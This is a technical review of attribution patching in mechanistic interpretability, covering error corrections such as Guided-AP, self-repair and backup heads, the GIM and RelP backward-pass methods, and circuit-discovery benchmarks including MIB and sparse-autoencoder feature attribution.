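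The confidence levels depend on the estimates being roughly unbiased and the run results being roughly normally distributed, without a long tail on one side. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this tended to be true. They suggest that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs, may be more reliable but would take more compute.

A low bound also doesn't rule out components that matter only in combination. At $p = 0.01$, any particular pair appears together in one run out of 10,000, so its interaction barely affects the result. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives examples from ten heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2. Replacing only head 0 of layer 10, head 9 of layer 9 or head 11 of layer 4 with its average activation had almost no effect, but these heads contributed substantially in pairs.

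Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that circuit evaluations vary widely with the ablation method and the prompts. A bound on missed effects therefore applies only to the kind of patch and the prompts used to calculate it.

### Correcting estimates on a single prompt

A bound limits how large the missed effects can be, but it doesn't improve the individual estimates. Zhang and colleagues try to improve them with a method called Guided-AP. An exact patch shows a component's true effect and the error in its AtP estimate. If other components have similar errors, that one measurement can help correct their estimates too.

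On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors tend to share a sign, so the estimates are mostly too high or mostly too low. In Gemma-2-9B, however, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in only 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. Attribution patching also tends to make similar errors on the same component across prompts for the same task.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP works on one layer at a time, with a budget of 256 exact patches:

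1. Compute AtP estimates for all neurons in the layer, sort them by absolute value and divide them into eight groups of equal size.
2. Choose eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly. This is the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its exact effect, and take the median of these 64 errors.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest absolute estimates outside the pilot.
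5. Use the exact effect for every patched neuron, and add the median error to the estimate for every other neuron.

Suppose there are eight components and a budget of four patches. The pilot uses two patches, one on a component from the upper half of the ranking and one on a component from the lower half. These happen to be D and E. Their errors are 0.12 and 0.08, so the median error is 0.10. The other two patches go to A and B.

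| Component | AtP estimate | Exact effect | Error | Guided-AP result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 2.60 (verified) |
| B | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 (verified) |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 (shifted) |
| D | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 (pilot) |
| E | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.38 (pilot) |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 (shifted) |
| G | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 (shifted) |
| H | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.15 (shifted) |

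The remaining errors are 0.01 for G and 0.12 for H, a total of 0.13. The estimate for H was nearly right before the shift and is now worse. Using all four patches on the largest estimates, A to D, would leave a total error of 0.31 in E to H.

The example also shows why the pilot has to be representative. If a researcher verified A to D and shifted the rest by the median error of those four, the shift would be 0.26 and the total error would rise to 0.77. Large estimates often have unusually large errors. In the real experiments, this shortcut increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it for IOI on Gemma.

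Zhang and colleagues prove that the reduction in total error equals

$$H - E - C$$

where $H$ is how much the best possible common shift would help, $E$ is what the researcher loses by estimating that shift from a sample, and $C$ is the extra error that verification alone would have removed. In the example, this is 0.20 − 0 − 0.02 = 0.18. On Gemma, the pilot achieved 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best shift, so $E$ was small.

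The median is the right choice for this measure of error because it minimizes the sum of absolute deviations, and a few extreme errors hardly affect it. Using the mean of the same 64 errors instead cut the improvement on Gemma from 17% to 5% for IOI. Dividing the neurons into groups mattered much less, since a plain random sample did about as well.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time on verifying the largest estimates. They measured the average absolute error over all neurons in three layers of each model, using the logit difference:

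| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% lower | 26% lower | 20% lower |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% lower | 12% lower | 11% lower |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% lower | 18% lower | 14% lower |

The correction reduced error on Gemma in at least 96 of 100 prompt groups for each task. The results for the largest model cover fewer prompts, with only ten groups for IOI. Numerical rounding doesn't explain the gains, since the improvement on Gemma was still 16% to 25% when Zhang and colleagues recalculated the final logits at higher precision for both the correction and the exact effects.

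These percentages are reductions in errors that were already small. In a comparison on 30 of the Gemma prompt groups, the uncorrected estimates for factual completion had a total error of 1.83% of the total effect size. Verification reduced this to 1.73%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 1.23%. Both took about 1.3 seconds per layer, far less than HVP correction.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On Gemma, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to reach an average error below 1% for IOI, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds and 2,416 patches. For subject-verb agreement, verification alone reached the same target with 32 patches in 0.43 seconds, about a third of the time Guided-AP took. For factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20% at its standard budget.

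### Learning from earlier prompts

Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from one set of prompts and apply it to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on all the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts and evaluated the results on 100 new prompts.

The method uses the measured errors to correct the estimate of a head's average effect over many new prompts. It adds the head's average measured error to its average AtP estimate, which requires no exact patches on those prompts. It also uses the measured errors to choose which heads to verify on a new prompt, by predicting the size of each head's error and patching the heads with the largest predictions. The correction depends on the average signed error, but the choice of heads depends on the error's size. If a head's error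 is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the correction is zero, but the head is still worth verifying because its estimate is off by 0.5 on every prompt.

The table shows how the error changed relative to a baseline. For average effects, the baseline is the uncorrected AtP estimates. For choosing what to verify, the baseline is patching the largest estimates with the same total compute, spread over a projected 10,000 prompts.

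| Task and model | Average effects | Choosing 16 heads per prompt | Choosing 128 heads per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen3-8B | 5% higher | 12% lower | 7% lower |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | 52% higher | 29% higher | 12% lower |
| Factual, Qwen3-8B | 75% lower | 20% higher | 2% lower |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-7B | 79% lower | 18% higher | 2% higher |
| Agreement, Qwen3-8B | 19% lower | 3% lower | 4% lower |
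| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | 25% lower | 2% lower | 3% lower |

The correction worked very well for average effects on factual completion, even though the calibration covered only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B. The other heads kept their original estimates. For subject-verb agreement, the improvements in average effects were not statistically clear.

The 52% increase on IOI probably comes from how the method chooses its calibration data. It patches each head on the prompts where that head's estimates are largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's average error is 0.1 over all prompts but 0.3 on the prompts selected for calibration, adding 0.3 leaves an error of 0.2 in the other direction. Using verified components to correct the rest on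 a single prompt has much the same problem. A random calibration sample would avoid it, but would use most of its patches on heads that hardly matter.

Learned selection also did poorly on factual completion when only a few exact patches were allowed. The heads with the largest estimates included those with the largest errors, so it was hard to improve on ordinary verification.

Calibration saves compute overall only in analyses of many prompts. In the settings where it helped, Zhang and colleagues project that correcting average effects would save more compute than calibration uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection with 16 patches per prompt would take 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, a range that includes a variant calibrated with HVPs. For an analysis of 100 prompts, ordinary verification was better in every setting they tested. The IOI set in the Pythia study had 120 prompt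 pairs, so calibration would probably not save compute overall in a study of that size.

### Finding components without measuring them all

Lower error hardly changed which components the methods ranked as most important. On single prompts, both Guided-AP and ordinary verification found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in a layer. Across prompts, learned selection usually made no clear difference to the share of the top ten found, though it lowered that share by 3 to 7 percentage points in some IOI settings with 16 patches per prompt. In one case, the variant calibrated with HVPs reduced the average error by 11% but found 97.0% of the top ten instead of 99.2%.

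One reason is that the average error weights every component equally. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP applies the same shift to the estimates for the 14,080 neurons it doesn't patch. Slightly better estimates for thousands of unimportant neurons can reduce the average error a lot without moving any of those neurons into the top ten. The shift also can't change the order of two unpatched neurons whose estimates have the same sign. In the invented example, the ranking from A to H is the same before and after the correction.

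Someone who only wants to find the important components therefore has little reason to use Guided-AP. The 64 patches in the pilot would be better used to verify more of the largest estimates. Guided-AP is more useful to someone who needs accurate effect sizes for a whole layer, for example to compare how two models distribute a behaviour across their neurons.

The pilot is also a poor check for false negatives, because each neuron has less than a 0.5% chance of being in it. If a single important neuron has a very small AtP estimate, the pilot will almost certainly miss it, and even if the pilot included it, its error would have little effect on the median. Random subsets work better here because every neuron appears in many of the runs.

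## Self-repair and altered backward passes

The corrections described so far are all meant to estimate the exact patch effect more accurately. But patching a component that contributes heavily to the model's output can have little effect, because other parts of the model compensate for the change. Because of this self-repair, the exact patch effect may not be the right target. Some methods with a different target keep attribution patching's single backward pass but change its rules, partly to estimate the effect of changing several components at once.

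### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when a name mover fails. Nanda gives the example of head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. Setting its output to zero significantly increases the direct contributions that a backup head and a negative name mover in later layers make to the answer.

Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.8 if the name mover stops working. Exact patching of the name mover lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Patching the backup head has no effect, because it does nothing while the name mover works. Exact patching of each head separately would therefore rank both near the bottom, although patching them together lowers the logit difference by 2.0.

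Nanda calls this serial redundancy, because the second head responds to damage in the first. In parallel redundancy, two heads do the same job at the same time and neither responds to the other. Patching handles this case much better, because noising one head removes its contribution and leaves the other's unchanged.

GPT-2 may have developed backup heads because of attention dropout, which Nanda believes OpenAI used in training. Dropout sets each attention weight to zero with 10% probability, so a model that relies on one head for a crucial connection risks losing it. Newer language models are mostly trained without dropout, but they still show self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families and sizes when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. Researchers therefore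 can't recover a head's contribution by multiplying its patch effect by a fixed factor.

The amount of self-repair also depends on the replacement activation. Nanda notes that a backup head may stay inactive if it doesn't detect damage in the replacement activation.

### When a wrong estimate is useful

As Nanda suggests, a gradient can still flag a head whose loss the model repairs. Suppose we move the name mover's activation gradually from its clean value ($t=0$) to its noise value ($t=1$), and the metric changes by

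$$-2t + 1.8t^2$$

The squared term is the backup head's response, which starts slowly and grows. The exact effect of the full step is −0.2, but the slope at the start is −2, so the AtP estimate is −2. Denoising reverses the step, so the exact effect is +0.2. The estimate is then −1.6, which has the wrong sign but is still large enough to put the head near the top of a ranking by absolute value.

This works only if the repair is nonlinear. If the backup head's response were $1.8t$ instead, the estimate would be −0.2 and the name mover would still go undetected. The backup head's estimate is also small if its output hardly differs between the two prompts, because its patch difference is close to zero.

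Verification with activation patching would also discard the name mover, because its exact patch effect is −0.2. A researcher has to measure its direct effect to confirm that it matters.

Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute exactly, so finding heads like this doesn't require a gradient error that happens to reveal them. But a ranking by direct effect would miss components that affect the output only through other components, such as the heads in layers 7 and 8 that feed into the name movers.

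### Self-repair inside the attention softmax

Edin, Christensen and colleagues found that self-repair can also happen within a single attention head. They describe it in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, a revised version of their 2025 paper *GIM*, which is named after their method for dealing with the problem, Gradient Interaction Modifications.

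Suppose a query has attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 on three positions, and the values there add 1, 1 and 0 to the metric per unit of attention. The first two positions each get a weight of 0.498, so the metric is 0.997. A patch that lowers the first score to 0 then has the following consequences:

1. The first position's exponential falls from 148 to 1, and its weight falls to 0.007.
2. The sum of the exponentials falls by about half, so the second position's weight rises to 0.987.
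3. The second value adds as much to the metric as the first did, so the metric falls only to 0.993.

If the patch lowers both scores to 0, each position gets a third of the attention and the metric falls to 0.667. Lowering both scores therefore has 100 times the effect of lowering one.

The gradient is small for the same reason. Write $s_j$ for the attention scores of one query, $a_j$ for the weights and $g_j$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight. Then

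$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, every term is close to zero. This differs from saturation, which requires one weight to be near 1. The QK fix doesn't help either, because it correctly computes that this one patch lowers the metric by only 0.003.

To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted cases in which at least two positions had more than 1% of the attention and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. Ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is expected because they selected cases with nearly equal gradients, so the counts are more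 informative, although they depend on the chosen thresholds.

### The rules that GIM changes

GIM changes three rules in the backward pass:

- **Softmax:** GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and uses the resulting flatter weights to compute the gradient.
- **Normalization:** It holds the normalization factor constant.
- **Products:** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. These products are queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

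In the example with three positions, the temperature raises the third position's weight from 0.003 to 0.039, which makes the gradient about 11 times as large. The table shows the effect of this change alone.

| Patch | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score falls to 0 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.095 |
| First two scores fall to 0 | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.189 |

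The new estimate is much closer to the joint effect and much further from the effect of lowering one score. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the patch changes. Patching a single earlier component that feeds both keys can lower both scores, and the exact patch effect is then the −0.330 in the second row. GIM assumes that every patch changes all the interacting scores together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

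The rule for products, which halves the gradient, has a similar limitation. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, so the product is $20x^2$, or 180 at $x=3$. Replacing $x$ with zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, and halving it gives the right answer. But if the noise prompt changes $x$ from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. Halving also causes an error if a component affects only the query, since the product is then linear in that component and the ordinary gradient is exact. They acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes unequally to the two factors.

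Despite this, halving accounted for more of GIM's success than the softmax rule did. Edin and colleagues used each version of the method to rank the words in a prompt, then measured how much the output fell when they replaced the highest-ranked words with whitespace. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, dropping the halving rule always lowered this score by at least 0.09. Dropping the softmax rule changed it by 0.05 or less in 26 of the 30, so the correction for attention self-repair contributed little on this test. They didn't repeat the comparison on the circuit benchmark, where the result might be different.

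### GIM on a circuit benchmark

The main evidence for GIM comes from a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, designed to favour methods that recover the relevant causal pathways precisely and concisely. Its circuit track ranks the edges of a model, keeps a given fraction of them and replaces the activations on all the others with noise activations. If $m$ is the logit difference, the circuit's recovery is

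$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all edges noised})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all edges noised})}$$

The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ as the fraction of edges kept goes from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1, because removing edges that reduce the logit difference can raise it above the full model's. If the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully noised model −3 and the circuit 6, then $f$ is 9/6 = 1.5.

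GIM had an average CPR of 2.13 across 11 combinations of model and task. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the two prompts, scored 1.56. Edge attribution patching (EAP) with ordinary gradients scored 0.93, and a random ranking scored 0.27. GIM beat EAP in all 11 combinations.

GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG on a second score, CMD, which measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's. The benchmark ranks edges by absolute value for CMD, so distinguishing positive from negative effects doesn't help. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come from getting the signs right. A high CPR can therefore mean that a circuit outperforms the model rather than behaves like it.

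Three of the combinations also have results for exact patching of every edge. Zhang and Wang later ran their five-step second-order correction on the same public test set:

| Model and task | EAP | Exact edge patching | Five-step HVP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |

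GIM scores much higher than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, which suggests that the exact effect of each edge is not the ideal basis for choosing a circuit. The size of the gap is uncertain, because some other difference, such as the number of prompts used for the ranking, may have lowered the scores for exact patching. The five-step correction estimates the same single-edge effects, so it should score about as well as exact patching, but its CPR is about 0.5 higher on both tasks. GIM still scores higher than the five-step correction on both.

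### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) also changes the backward pass, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge it by its agreement with exact patching. It multiplies the patch difference by a propagation coefficient instead of a gradient. The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts with a model's output score and divides it among the activations of each earlier layer, aiming to keep the total constant. To compute them, RelP runs an ordinary backward pass but treats the normalization factors, the attention weights and part of each activation function as constants. GELU, for example, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor constant, so at $x=1$ the coefficient is 0.84, while the true slope is 1.08. The coefficient gives the exact change in GELU's output if the input falls to zero. RelP also halves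 the gradient at the products in gated MLPs, which gives the exact change if both factors fall to zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates sometimes correlated much better with the exact effects than attribution patching's did. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. A few very bad estimates can greatly lower a correlation, and Nanda had found that the first MLP's output is particularly hard to approximate in GPT-2 Small. The correlation also doesn't show whether RelP's estimates are the right size, since doubling them all wouldn't change it.

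RelP holds the attention weights constant, so no gradient reaches the queries or keys and their estimates are zero. Its estimates also omit any effect an earlier head has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the name movers. The published comparison covers residual streams, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but not queries and keys.

### Better circuits and worse patch effects

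Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the exact effects of patching single heads, and measured the error for the five heads with the largest effects. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The results for IOI are the clearest, because the second-order corrections removed most of the error there in four of the five models. This suggests that the estimates and the exact patches measured the same thing.

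| Model, on IOI | AtP error | GIM error | Top five found by AtP | Top five found by GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | 55% | 88% | 75% |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 34% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 26% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 25% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 31% | 78% | 68% |

The one exception was Greater-Than on GPT-2 Small, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41% but found slightly fewer of the top five heads.

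It is unclear which of GIM's rules caused the errors. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation, but they describe only the change to the softmax. Their other results are more mixed. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, GIM found far fewer of the top five heads than attribution patching did, but the two methods had the same rank correlation with the exact effects over all heads (0.719).

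Zhang and Wang don't take their result as a refutation of GIM, because GIM aims to find faithful circuits rather than to predict the effect of patching one component. A small example shows how a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. Let three heads A, B and C have activations of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt, and let the metric be

$$2\max(A, B) + 0.5\,C$$

The clean metric is 2.5. Noising A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still active, while noising C lowers the metric by 0.5. A researcher who can keep only one head and goes by these exact effects will choose C, which preserves 20% of the metric. Suppose another method divides the joint effect of A and B between them and gives each a score of −1. These scores wrongly predict the effect of patching either head alone, but a researcher who uses them will keep A or B, which preserves 80% of the metric.

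A and B form an OR gate, so exact patching can find them too if the researcher uses denoising. The failure in the example therefore comes from noising one head at a time, not from measuring effects exactly.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict for input words in BERT. The paper compared two versions of LRP with the exact effect of masking each word alone. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the softmax and halves it at products, while CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, as RelP does. The paper also tested both versions by removing many words in order of their scores and measuring how much more the prediction worsened when the highest-scored words were removed first.

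| Ranking method | Correlation with exact effects, short reviews | Removal score, short reviews | Correlation with exact effects, long reviews | Removal score, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of each word | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, AttnLRP had the better removal score but agreed much less with the exact effects. On the long ones, both methods had about twice the removal score of the exact effects. In long reviews, many words probably express the same opinion, so masking any one of them changes little.

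However, a good removal score doesn't make a method's individual scores meaningful. You et al. show that with the halving rule, the scores can depend on how a programmer groups a multiplication. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model computes 2 × 3 first, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Ordinary gradients and exact patch effects are the same for both groupings.

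GIM's score for a component is therefore best used to decide whether to include it in a circuit, not to estimate its patch effect. A small exact patch effect doesn't show that GIM was wrong to include the component. Patching the suspected group together is a better check. In the example with the backup head, noising the name mover alone lowers the logit difference by 0.2, while noising both heads lowers it by 2.0. This check takes one extra run per prompt pair if the researcher already suspects the right two heads, but testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt pair.

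## Agreement with known circuits and use on sparse features

Researchers use attribution patching mostly to find circuits, and they often judge it by the circuits it finds instead of comparing its estimates with exact patch effects. A good circuit is only indirect evidence of accurate estimates, since a method can identify the right connections even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate.

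### Recovering circuits found by hand

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP) in 2023 on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. The tasks were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, and Docstring, in which a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. They averaged each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs and kept the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

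The baseline was Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a search based on exact patching. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backward from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting it if the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold. Because ACDC tests each edge only once, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. EAP needs only three passes for each prompt pair.

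To score a ranking, they compared its top $k$ edges with the hand-found circuit for every value of $k$. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the circuit, and 40 of the top 60 edges are in the circuit. The method has then found 80% of the circuit and wrongly kept 20 of the other 950 edges, or about 2%. Plotting the first percentage against the second for every $k$ gives an ROC curve, and a larger area under it (AUC) means a better ranking.

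EAP had the largest area on IOI and Greater-Than. On Docstring, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, a metric that plain EAP can't use. Syed and colleagues present these results as curves and don't list the areas.

On IOI, the scores separated the circuit from the rest of the model fairly well. In the version Syed and colleagues published in 2024, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.14 for edges in the circuit and 0.008 for all other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had an absolute score above 0.25.

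The signs of the scores also made sense for the heads that write the answer. Edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, because noising them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the heads that push against the right name mostly had positive ones. Scores for edges from heads earlier in the circuit centred on zero. These earlier heads include the previous-token head L4H11, whose effect attribution patching badly underestimates. Syed and colleagues couldn't check whether the small scores were right, because exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 Small took too much compute.

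On the Docstring task, estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) correlated only weakly with the exact patching effects. The worst errors examined all involved edges from the token or position embeddings, where Nanda had expected the method to work badly. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept recovered the Docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

### Why a matching circuit is weaker evidence

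A hand-found circuit records which edges belong to it, but usually not how large their effects are, so the comparison tests only the ranking.

The circuit may also be wrong. If the people who found it missed an edge with a large effect, an accurate estimate will rank that edge highly and the test will count this as a mistake. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits are imperfect. They also point out that this kind of test is impossible for tasks nobody understands yet, where an automatic method would be most useful.

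A correct circuit can include components with almost no patch effect, such as the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit. A method that reproduced every patch effect exactly would rank these components low, which would reduce its score when its ranking is compared with the circuit.

Mueller and colleagues removed the uncertainty about the reference circuit by training a small transformer to carry out a simplified IOI circuit that they had specified in advance. The model has six layers of four heads. Because they knew which edges were in the circuit, they could score each method by its AUC, where guessing gives about 0.5:

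| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

The usual form of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input embeddings. The other form blends the activations separately at each layer.

Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples may have hurt its score. But extra noise would pull the score toward 0.5, and 0.28 means that exact patching usually ranked the circuit's edges below the others. EAP scored 0.73, so it can't have closely reproduced that ranking, which shows that a method can agree with a known circuit without agreeing with exact patching.

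### Standing on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores circuits by CPR, which measures how well a circuit supports the right answer, and by CMD, which measures how far its behaviour is from the full model's. The averages below cover 11 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

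| Ranking method | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 |

On CMD, plain EAP is about as good as the methods that average gradients. Compared with EAP-IG on blended inputs, it was better in three combinations, worse in four and tied in four. On CPR, it was worse in all 11.

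The difference probably comes from the signs of the estimates, which matter only for CPR. Under CPR, an edge that helps the correct answer drops out of the circuit if its estimate has the wrong sign.

The clearest case is IOI on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where EAP's CMD was 0.15, far better than the 0.72 of a random ranking, but its CPR was only 0.26. A method whose circuits recover nothing until every edge is included would still get 0.25, because the benchmark tests no circuit size between half the edges and all of them and interpolates linearly between them. EAP seems to have found edges that matter in this model without identifying which ones help. EAP-IG on blended inputs had a CPR of 1.63, so averaging the gradients fixed most of the problem.

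The poor results for node attribution patching are weak evidence about its accuracy. MIB counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes reaches its edge limit quickly. The replacement activation also affects the scores. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP with average activations instead of activations from a matched prompt, its average CMD rose to 0.19. This is expected, because the benchmark tests circuits with matched prompts.

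Exact edge patching took too long on the larger models. Where it was feasible, its CMD was slightly better than EAP's for IOI on GPT-2 Small (0.02 against 0.03) but much worse for both tasks on Qwen (0.49 against 0.15, and 0.36 against 0.07). Mueller and colleagues suggest that interactions between edges are one reason. A method's MIB score is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate its estimates are.

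### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. It also tried a hybrid that added a fourth set of scores, from a method that learns which edges to remove. The table shows the CPR of each:

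| Ranking method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Average of these three | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

On IOI, the average of the three methods beat each one individually, even on Qwen, where EAP alone was no better than chance. This suggests that the methods make partly different errors, some of which cancel in the average. Averaging didn't help on the multiple-choice task.

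Small gaps in this table mean little because the scores may come from different test sets. The teams' entries were scored on a private set, but the figures for EAP and EAP-IG match those Mueller and colleagues gave for the public one. The gains on IOI are large enough to hold despite this difference, since EAP-IG on blended inputs scored 1.89 and 1.73 on the private set.

Another team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of a task's prompts and negative on others. The team rescored the edges on many random resamples of the training data and discarded those whose scores kept changing sign. The resulting circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but plain EAP was often close behind, and both methods scored 0.01 for IOI on Llama-3.1-8B.

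Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best across the two scores, and they didn't compare the methods' compute use. Another option is to change the backward pass, as GIM and RelP do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP works well on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks.

### Estimating the effects of sparse features

A single neuron or head often takes part in several unrelated computations, which makes a circuit built from them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features, that each tend to stand for one concept. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation $x$ as

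$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input.

To patch a feature, a researcher changes $f_i$ and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The AtP estimate is then

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(f_i) = \left(f_i^{\text{noise}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right) v_i^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

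If a feature's activation goes from 0 to 3, and the metric falls by 0.4 for each unit added along the feature's direction, the estimate is −1.2. The feature gets a nonzero estimate even though it is inactive on the clean prompt, because the patch comes after the SAE's nonlinearity. Patching neurons after their nonlinearity has the same advantage.

An implementation would normally compute $\epsilon$ as $x$ minus the reconstruction. Raising $f_i$ then changes the reconstruction and $\epsilon$ by opposite amounts, so their sum doesn't change and every feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating $\epsilon$ as a constant when they compute the gradients for features.

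SAEs greatly increase the number of components. Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, one of the smallest language models in use, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each of these 18 SAEs has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the stream, which makes about 590,000 features at every token position. Patching each feature separately at every position of a ten-token prompt would take 5.9 million runs.

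Sparsity makes most of this work unnecessary. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has a patch difference of zero, so its exact effect is zero and it doesn't need testing. If each SAE had 50 active features at each position on each prompt, at most 100 could differ between the prompts at that position, and the ten-token prompt would need at most 18,000 runs. That is feasible for one prompt pair but still slow for hundreds of pairs or a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the features in the same three passes.

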